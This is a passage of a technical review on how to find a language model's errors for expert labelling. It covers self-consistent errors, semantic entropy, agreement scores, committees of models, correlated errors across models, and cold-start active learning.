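| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The collapse of semantic entropy looks dramatic, but much of it follows from the definition. A self-consistent error has zero entropy, or very nearly, so it can at best tie with a right answer. It ties with every stable right answer and ranks below every unstable one. Since ties count as half, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that are stable. In the invented pool, 700 of the 800 right answers are stable, so the AUROC for the stable errors is 0.44. (Two of the measured values slightly exceed 0.5, probably because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples instead of the 15 that defined the errors.)

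The other rows are more informative, because those scores don't depend on agreement between samples. Answer probability and P(True) could have separated self-consistent errors from right answers, but they did so much less well than with inconsistent errors, and answer probability was sometimes no better than guessing. Probes held up best. However, Tan and colleagues trained them on sets where every error was self-consistent, and a searcher would first have to find such errors. In the invented pool, labelling 100 of the 780 stable answers at random would turn up only about ten. (Tan and colleagues' own remedy is to add a probe on a second model, which belongs with the committee methods of the next section.)

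They also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The self-consistent errors may not occur on the same questions at every size, since a larger model may correct some of them and give more consistent answers to questions where a smaller model's answers varied.

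Either way, repeated sampling finds a smaller share of the errors as the model improves. If a better model made 60 unstable errors in the invented pool instead of 120, and still made 80 stable ones, the highest possible recall from searching only the unstable answers would fall from 60% to 43%.

### How many errors have high agreement

In the main study of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement was positively correlated with correctness in every comparison, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

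The table gives results for GPQA. The last column, calculated from Ding's figures, is the share of each model's errors that had at least 80% agreement.

| Model | Answers wrong | Answers with ≥80% agreement | Of these, wrong | Share of errors with ≥80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct answer | 48% | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning first | 42% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
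| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

Premise 2 clearly fails here. For GPT-4.1, labelling every answer with less than 80% agreement would give a yield of about 65%, compared with 52% from random selection, but would find only about three in ten errors. The method works better on GPT-4.1-mini when that model reasons before answering. The same rule would then give a yield of about 62%, compared with 42% from random selection, and find about six in ten errors.

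GPQA may be an unusually hard case. Its questions have only four options, so wrong answers coincide more easily than in free text, and Ding notes that a few questions appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled. The 80% threshold is also looser than Tan and colleagues' requirement that every sample agree. On AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, confident errors were often spread over several answers.

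Some of the agreement on GPQA also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. A searcher should probably reshuffle the options before each sample, because some errors that look stable under a fixed order would then show up as varying answers and be easier to find.

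Many of the errors still persisted across prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts.

Newer models showed a similar pattern in a smaller check, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding could not control the temperature, and 48 questions are too few for precise estimates.

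*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied a concept across related prompts, and found that the more consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be. These results may help someone choose between models, but they offer little help in finding one model's errors.

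### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can also be consistently wrong on a question it answers correctly under a different prompt. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions with the same six-out-of-six test as *HACK*. They then asked them again after an introduction in which either a child asks for help with a school project or two students take a hard test. As in *HACK*, a sizeable share of the resulting errors (10–40%) counted as certain.

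One of the errors came from an instruction-tuned Mistral model. It could name the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's introduction it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99 and almost no semantic entropy.

Simhi and colleagues then checked whether the confident errors were noise. For the same Mistral model on TriviaQA, they compared the sets of confident errors under each introduction, dividing the number of errors in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 36% when they measured certainty by probability and 19% by semantic entropy. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 7–8%, so some confident errors recur from one context to another.

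Most do not, though. Every one of these questions got a stable right answer under a plain prompt and a wrong one under another, so sampling ten times with one prompt can miss the problem. Spreading the ten samples over several prompts should reveal it, but would not help with errors from ignorance, which this experiment left out.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its errors more confident. Under the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B's errors were about as certain as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

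### Later errors in long answers

A long answer can contain many claims, and one score for the whole answer can't identify which are false. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies and broke them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions it might answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy across the questions. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

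Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy becomes a weaker sign of error after the first mistake. In long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, false claims that directly followed another false claim had about 30% less semantic entropy than the first false claim in the run. These later false claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti's explanation is that once a model has written a false statement, it treats it as given and quickly becomes confident again.

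A search may still find some of these claims despite their lower entropy, because true claims may have even lower entropy. But the lower entropy suggests starting from the first uncertain claim and checking the claims that follow it, even if they look stable.

### Models that reason first

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of this reasoning in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by testing two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with reasoning on or off using the same parameters. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks eight times.

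For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two wrong answers picked at random would be identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular answer $a$. If three of four wrong answers are the same, $C$ is 0.5. Reasoning raised the average of $C$ in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The increase held up when Althoubi compared only problems that gave at least two wrong answers in both modes.

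So reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike, which makes them harder to find by looking for disagreement among samples. It also makes errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

Turning reasoning on had little net effect on how well agreement worked as a score. The AUROC of agreement was between 0.87 and 0.96 with reasoning off and between 0.81 and 0.94 with it on, so Premise 1 holds well for these models. The probability of the final answer's own tokens was less dependable. In a predictor that combined six signals for the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability counted towards the answer being right with reasoning off, but towards it being wrong with reasoning on.

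Althoubi also explains why AUROCs tend to be lower on multiple-choice questions. When a model guesses, a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so no score can separate them. On GPQA, agreement among Gemma-3-12B's answers had an AUROC of only 0.605, but more than half of the model's right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the highest AUROC it could have reached was 0.735.

Del and colleagues compared agreement with stated confidence in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also tried the plain average of the two. These are the mean AUROCs:

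| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two samples, combining agreement and stated confidence did better than either score alone with eight. This is probably because two samples either match or they don't, so agreement has only two possible values and leaves many questions tied. Stated confidence can rank the questions within each group, including those with stable answers. This gives self-consistent errors some chance of being found while using little compute, although Del and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from finding such errors.

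The reasoning models in these tests are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. If the trend in model size continues, repeated sampling should miss a larger share of those systems' errors, but no experiment here measures that share.

### How many samples, and at what temperature

Whether an answer counts as stable depends partly on how many samples are drawn. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, 10 samples will all agree in about 60% of cases, and 20 samples in about 36%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that semantic entropy computed from counts is too low at the usual sample sizes. Better formulas can reduce the bias, but *SENECA* (2026) notes that no general method of estimating entropy from samples removes it altogether.

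Temperature has a large effect too. At temperature $T$, a model raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 94%, and the chance that 15 samples will all give the wrong answer rises from about 4% to 40%.

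Under Tan and colleagues' definition, some self-consistent errors would become inconsistent at a higher temperature. Simhi and colleagues did find more confident errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. At very low temperatures the samples hardly vary, and *Generating with Confidence* (2023) predicts that methods based on repeated sampling will not work.

Raising the temperature also makes the model give more poor answers to questions it would normally get right. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a balance between diversity and accuracy, and recommend a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Someone who mainly wants to find hidden errors has reason to prefer the higher temperature, but will have to label more right answers.

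Sampling ten answers to each of 1,000 questions takes 10,000 calls to the model. That is usually worthwhile when each label takes an expert an hour. It can be expensive with reasoning models, because every sample includes a new chain of reasoning, which Del and colleagues allowed to run to tens of thousands of tokens. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and that grouping the answers takes little compute compared with generating them.

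The number of samples can also vary from question to question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) samples only until its estimate of the semantic entropy is precise enough. In a simulation on existing samples, Ding stopped once a consensus had formed, and needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

That rule saves the most samples on questions with stable answers, which suits someone who wants the majority answer. Someone searching for errors could instead stop as soon as two answers disagree, since that is enough to mark the question as unstable. This would save fewer samples, because the questions with stable answers, 780 of the 1,000 in the invented pool, would still need the full number.

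## Query by committee and disagreement between models

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, comparing its answers with each other won't expose the error, but comparing them with another model's might. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced disagreement between models as an active learning method. The method trains every committee member on the same labelled examples, picking each member at random from all the models that fit those examples perfectly. It then looks for an item that half the members put in one category and half in the other, gets its label, and trains a new committee with that label included.

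A guessing game illustrates query by committee. The learner has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each label tells it whether its guess is too high or too low. If it guesses at random, most guesses soon fall outside the range that is still possible and give it no new information. If it instead picks the number that most evenly splits a large committee with members spread across that range, the guess falls near the middle and the label roughly halves the range. Each label then provides about one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. After 20 labels, the range is about a millionth of its original width.

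Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two. The algorithm draws an item at random and gets a prediction from each member. If the predictions match, it skips the item, and if they differ, it buys the label. After $n$ labels, it stops once it has skipped more than

$$t_n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{\pi^2(n+1)^2}{3\delta}$$

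items in a row, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With both set at 5%, a learner that has bought 20 labels stops after about 206 consecutive agreements. Freund and colleagues proved that for some kinds of problem the error rate falls exponentially with the number of labels. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise, and that the learner knows how likely each candidate rule was to be the right one before it saw any labels.

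They also showed that a learner can gain information quickly and still stay inaccurate on some items. Suppose it has two hidden numbers to find, and each applies to half the items. It could keep halving the possible range of one number, gaining a full bit from every label, and never improve on the other half. Drawing items at random before checking for disagreement avoids this, because items of both kinds keep turning up. A searcher who takes the highest-scoring questions from a pool lacks this protection.

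### Measuring disagreement

A common acquisition score for a committee is *vote entropy*. If $V(y)$ of the $C$ members give answer $y$ to question $x$, the score is

$$\text{VE}(x) = -\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\ln\frac{V(y)}{C}$$

The entropy of five models' answers is 0.95 nats when the answers split three, one and one, and zero when all five agree. The calculation is the same as for semantic entropy, except that the answers come from several models instead of repeated samples from one.

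Vote entropy ignores how sure each member is. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that takes this into account, known as BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement):

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over the members. The first term is the entropy of the committee's average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. These are the scores for two members choosing between answers A and B:

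| Probability each member gives to A | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.193 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

BALD gives a question a high score when two committee members are nearly certain of opposite answers, and zero when both are undecided in the same way. This helps it avoid the ambiguous questions that uncertainty sampling tends to select, where every member divides its probability between the same two reasonable answers. But BALD also gives zero when both members are nearly certain of the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

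Houlsby and colleagues derived the formula by asking which item's label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly is usually impractical because it requires the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters and a refit for every possible answer to every item. They instead computed how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label, which is mathematically the same quantity but needs only the committee members' predictions.

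Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) selects inputs whose labels are expected to reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that this may do little to improve predictions, and that BALD ignores which inputs the user cares about. A learner using BALD could therefore use its labels to narrow down parameters that barely affect the predictions the user needs.

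### What the theorems guarantee

The theory behind committees starts from the *version space*, the set of candidate models that fit every label so far. The *region of disagreement* contains the items on which at least two of those candidates differ. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner built a simple algorithm from these ideas, which Dasgupta calls CAL. It takes items one at a time and requests a label only for those inside the region. The candidates all agree on any item outside it, so CAL records their shared answer as the label.

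In the first section, a learner that used a single classifier never queried one of four groups of data. Keeping a set of candidate classifiers solves this problem. After a first sample from the two outer groups, every dividing point between them is still a candidate, so both inner groups lie in the region of disagreement and the learner will query them.

The number of labels CAL needs depends on how fast the region shrinks. To measure this, Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient*, written here as $\Delta$:

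$$\Delta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{\Pr\big[x \in \text{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big]}{r}$$

In this formula, $h^*$ is the best candidate, $B(h^*, r)$ is the set of candidates that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of the items, and DIS is the region where those candidates disagree. When the task is to find one dividing point on a line, the nearby candidates lie on either side of the best one, so DIS covers at most $2r$ of the items and $\Delta$ is 2. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on this measure for decision trees.

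If one candidate is right about everything, CAL can reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ with roughly $\Delta d \log(1/\epsilon)$ labels, where $d$ measures how varied the candidates are. Random labelling needs about $d/\epsilon$ labels. Lowering the target error rate from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about 100 times as many labels with random labelling, but only about twice as many with CAL.

Active learning helps less when even the best candidate makes mistakes. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) credits Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford with an early algorithm for this case, and Hanneke with first using the disagreement coefficient to analyse it. Dasgupta reports that if the best candidate is wrong on a share $\nu$ of the items, active learning needs about $\Delta d\nu^2/\epsilon^2$ extra labels, compared with $d\nu/\epsilon^2$ for random labelling. With $\nu$ at 10%, active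 learning reduces the number of these extra labels by a factor of ten at most. In the worst case, no active learner can do better.

Sometimes new labels hardly shrink the region of disagreement. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, describes a learner looking for an unknown rectangle in a plane when every labelled point so far lies outside it. A tiny rectangle could still surround any unlabelled point, so each new label removes only one point from the region. A search for rare errors can start in the same position, because the errors could be almost anywhere until the first wrong answer is found.

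The query-by-committee theorems concern training a classifier, where each label helps by ruling out candidates. If the committee consists of finished models such as Llama and Mistral, a label rules out nothing, and the models will disagree about the same questions afterwards. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a committee of language models will find the target model's errors.

CAL also relies on one candidate always being right, because otherwise an answer shared by all the candidates could be wrong. No language model is always right. If every candidate gives the same wrong answer, the question lies outside the region of disagreement, and CAL would record that answer as correct. The version for imperfect candidates can also record wrong answers, because the labels it fills in match the best candidate's answers.

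The theorems fit better when the searcher trains a surrogate model to predict which questions the target will get wrong, because labels then rule out candidate surrogates. But the theorems only limit the surrogate's overall error rate. If the target gets 5% of its answers wrong, a surrogate that predicts no errors has an error rate of only 5%, yet it finds none of the wrong answers.

### Committees from one model or several

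A searcher can make a committee out of a single language model. One way is *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. Another is to train several *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters attached to the same base model. The searcher can also add random noise to the model's calculations or vary the prompt. Varying the prompt is the easiest method and the only one that needs no access to the model's internals.

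Committee members derived from the same model share most of what it learned, including its mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that if the members are nearly identical, their disagreement can be low even when the model is wrong. Varying the prompt has the same problem, since many of GPT-4.1's confident errors in Ding's experiment persisted across prompts written by different people. It is more useful for finding errors a model makes despite knowing the answer.

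Models from different developers are more likely to make different mistakes because their data and training methods differ. They aren't fully independent, since their training data may overlap. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend committee members of similar size and ability, and suggest giving less weight to less credible ones. A much weaker model would often disagree with the target simply because the weaker model was wrong.

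When a question has only one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them must be wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, so it is weaker evidence that the target model is wrong when the other model makes many mistakes.

### Comparing answers within and between models

Hamidieh and colleagues combined repeated sampling with a committee. Their score for disagreement between models, which they call epistemic uncertainty, subtracts the target's similarity to the other models from its similarity to itself:

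$$\text{EU} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j^{(i)})$$

Here $r_k$ is the target's $k$th answer, $r_j^{(i)}$ is the $j$th answer from model $i$ in a committee of $m$ models, and $s$ is the similarity of two answers. Suppose the target always gives the same wrong club when asked where Oasis first played. If two of the four models in a committee always give that club and the other two never do, the score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If all four always give it, the score is zero.

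They then add this to AU, the measure of variation within one model from the previous section. The within-model similarity cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j^{(i)})$$

Total uncertainty is therefore just the average dissimilarity between the target's answers and the committee's.

The main experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and each model was the target in turn. The ten tasks were seven sets of questions, school maths problems, translation from German and summarizing news articles. To keep the number of answers equal, Hamidieh and colleagues compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from the target alone.

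On every task, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC on average than variation within the target. The gains were largest on HotpotQA (0.15), where questions require combining facts from several documents, on the conversational questions in CoQA (0.14), and on translation (0.13). They were small on TruthfulQA, the maths problems and questions about scientific papers. With stronger targets on SimpleQA, using total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

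Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and kept the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model variation. Among these, disagreement between models was still significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is the most relevant result for premise 2, that few errors score low. It suggests that a committee can help rank questions that repeated sampling leaves tied. However, pooling may exaggerate the benefit, because the tasks differ in how often models are right and how similarly they word their answers.

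Hamidieh and colleagues also tested the scores as a guide to abstention. They let the models decline the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. These are the results for five of the tasks:

| Task | Variation within the target | Disagreement between models | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
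| CoQA | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| School maths | 54.8% | 54.0% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The gains are modest, and on two tasks total uncertainty did slightly worse than sampling the target alone. But it gave the lowest average error on all ten tasks over the full range of abstention rates. Disagreement between models was often a poor score by itself, as the TriviaQA result shows, and works best as a supplement to repeated sampling.

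The method works much better on some tasks than others. Across the datasets, disagreement between models had a higher AUROC where the models tended to be right on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72). When models are right together, they usually give similar answers, so a difference suggests an error. But two good summaries may have little in common, so in summarization disagreement is much weaker evidence of an error.

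Hamidieh and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak results on TruthfulQA, whose questions have many acceptable answers. Shared mistakes may also have contributed, because the questions target popular misconceptions that several models could have learned.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The number of stable errors that disagreement finds depends heavily on how often the second model repeats them. In the invented pool, the target gave 780 stable answers, 80 of them wrong. Suppose a second model answers each of those questions once and differs from the target on 70 of the 700 that the target got right. If it repeats 10% of the target's stable errors, it differs on the other 72, so labelling every disagreement finds 72 errors with 142 labels, a yield of 51%. If it repeats 60%, labelling every disagreement finds 32 errors with 102 labels, a yield of 31%. Labelling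 stable answers at random would yield about 10%.

Tan and colleagues report a figure close to the optimistic case. Llama-3.1-70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

They used this difference between models to build a *cross-model probe*. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the target's answer. One probe predicts from the target's hidden states whether the answer is wrong, another does the same from the verifier's, and the final score is a weighted average:

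$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s^{\text{target}} + \lambda\, s^{\text{verifier}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was chosen using a separate set of labelled answers. For self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the range of AUROCs from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when they came from different datasets.

A larger verifier from another developer worked best. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target model on science questions, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama-3.2-3B as a verifier raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B instead raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight on the verifier was 1, so the target's hidden states contributed nothing.

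The verifier can help without answering the question itself. But the method requires access to the verifier's hidden states and labelled errors to train the probes.

Much larger studies have found far more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions collected by two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among three wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

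More accurate models agreed more on their errors. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for the 71 models, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both answer incorrectly. Being from the same company added only about two percentage points on this leaderboard and seven on the other.

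In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, an even higher figure. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

The 15 models tested by Manrique and colleagues averaged 74.6% accuracy, and a majority vote beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together, which understates this result. The vote was less accurate than the best model partly because the weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, had equal votes. The errors are certainly correlated, since a majority of 15 models with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time if their mistakes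 were independent.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap between 9.6% and 87% comes from the question format. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers, where a model can be wrong in many ways. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, even models that guess will often pick the same wrong answer. One wrong option may also be especially tempting, so the 33% baseline that Kim and colleagues use is probably too low for many questions.

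The 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%, and a single failing model would always score 100%.

The studies also measure overlap on different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues include all of one model's stable errors, even on questions the second model gets right, while Kim and colleagues include only questions that both models get wrong. If a second model is right on 80% of the questions that produce stable errors in the target, and repeats the target's answer on half of the rest, the overlap is 10% by Tan's count and 50% by Kim's. Both counts are valid, and the two results may conflict much less than they seem to.

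To estimate how many of the target's errors a second model will miss, a searcher needs the first kind of figure, but 9.6% is probably too low for this purpose. An error that the second model repeats in 14 of 15 samples does not count as consistent, yet a searcher who samples that model once will usually see it agree with the target.

The results also depend on which models are compared. The 9.6% comes from a single pair in which the second model had five times as many parameters as the first. Someone checking the strongest available model has to use weaker ones, which will correctly answer fewer of the questions it gets wrong. But the leaderboards include closely related models. Two Llama models, one of them an image-reading version based on the other's family, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

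Multiple-choice questions can also make models seem to lack the same knowledge when they don't. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models on 500 questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Such a group might depend on knowledge that several models lack. Ali gave each model every question four times, moving the options to different letters each time. The pattern should have stayed with the question if it came from missing knowledge.

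The strongest pattern beyond overall ability depended on which letter marked the correct answer. This pattern relied heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the answer options were in their original order. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model was right in all four orders, only a marginal pattern remained, tied to a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

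Ali's test used only whether each answer was right, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement on wrong options in the other studies comes from letter preferences, but it does show that what looks like a gap in a committee's knowledge can have another cause. Shuffling the options separately for each model should keep a shared preference for one letter from looking like a shared belief.

Despite these warnings, other models can help identify a model's errors. In a check that Ali chose after seeing the data, agreement with two larger models identified Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than agreement among 100 of its own samples.

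### Choosing the committee and the questions

Adding more models doesn't necessarily make a search more efficient. All 15 models were wrong on only five of the 305 Colombian law questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 29 errors, so at least one other model was right on 24 of those questions, and labelling every question the models disagreed on would find all 24. But the models disagreed on 205 questions, so only 12% of the labelled questions would be Gemini errors, compared with 9.5% under random labelling.

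A searcher should therefore rank questions by how strongly the committee members disagree, instead of labelling every question on which any member dissents, and should probably give more weight to the more accurate members. Some disagreements will reveal bad questions rather than gaps in the target's knowledge. Among the hardest legal questions, Manrique and colleagues found some that referred to a document the models had not received, and one with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

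Choosing committee members is difficult because more accurate models give more trustworthy objections, but Kim and colleagues found evidence that they also share more of the target's errors. Whether two models come from different developers is only a rough guide to their independence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to estimate independence without labels. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. They then adjusted for similarities that came only from how often each character appeared.

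On ten separate benchmarks, the pairs of models with the least similar writing patterns shared fewer errors. Tieman and Markou measured shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, after adjusting for how often other models chose each wrong answer. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086. Comparing pairs by the meaning of their answers instead gave nearly equal averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

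After adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning, the correlation between dissimilar writing patterns and shared errors was only −0.22, so the method can't reliably identify an independent partner for a particular model. It could still help a searcher choose among candidates of similar ability, since it needs only their text. The level of overlap expected by chance is based on the assumption that two models' errors are independent of each other, so some of the remaining overlap may occur because the same questions are hard for both models.

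The searcher also has to decide which questions to send to the committee. Some earlier methods consult a second model only when the target's own answers vary. Hamidieh and colleagues' results favour consulting it when those answers are stable, because disagreement between models best separates right answers from wrong ones there. In the invented pool, asking a second model every question with a stable answer once would take 780 calls. If the second model repeated 10% of the target's 80 stable errors, 8 would stay hidden, and if it repeated 60%, 48 would. A third model would expose some of the hidden errors, but not those it also made.

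## Starting without labels and searching outward from the first errors found

When several models consistently give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers won't reveal the error, but errors already found might. A model that names the wrong venue for one little-known art exhibition may well do the same for others, so those are worth checking next. Scoring a question by the errors found on similar questions doesn't rely on the target model's confidence, so it could also find errors the model repeats every time. But the search needs some known errors to start from, and at first the searcher has none.

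Active learning researchers call the difficulty of starting without labels the *cold-start problem*. The usual solution is to label a random first batch, which works well when errors are common and spread out. If 20% of the answers in a pool are wrong, labeling 40 at random will find about eight errors. A random batch is much less useful when the model fails on a small, distinct group of questions. If that group makes up 1% of the pool, the probability that a batch of 40 misses it is $0.99^{40}$, or 0.67. The searcher would need 299 random labels for a 95% chance of including at least one question from the group.

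Semantic entropy avoids the problem because it needs no labels. Probes, surrogate models and searches that work outward from known errors all face it.

### Choosing a first batch

Early work on starting without labels concerned training classifiers. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber, 2020) used an existing language model, BERT, to choose the first sentences to label. Its method, ALPS, runs each sentence through BERT and computes the *surprisal* of a random 15% of its tokens. Surprisal is $-\log p(w \mid x)$, where $p$ is the probability BERT gives to token $w$ in sentence $x$, so rare or odd words score high. ALPS then clusters the sentences by these scores, with one cluster for each label needed, and picks the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster. Clustering keeps the batch from filling up with sentences that are odd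 in similar ways.

Yuan and colleagues tested ALPS on four text-classification tasks, labelling 100 sentences in each of ten rounds. On three of the tasks, ALPS produced more accurate classifiers than the alternatives in the early rounds. On the fourth, which used medical abstracts, choosing the sentences with the highest entropy gave the least accurate classifier.

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argued that small and large budgets call for opposite choices. In their mathematical model, the data fall into an easy region, which holds a share $p$ of the examples, and a hard one, and the learner masters each separately. With $m_1$ labels from the easy region and $m_2$ from the hard one, the overall error rate is

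$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

where $E$ falls as labels accumulate and a small $\alpha$ means that labels in the hard region achieve less. At first, extra labels do most good in the easy region, where each one removes a lot of error. Later there is little error left to remove there, and the hard region becomes the better choice. In one of their examples, $E(m) = e^{-m}$, $p$ is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, which puts the switch at a total of about $m = 4.7$.

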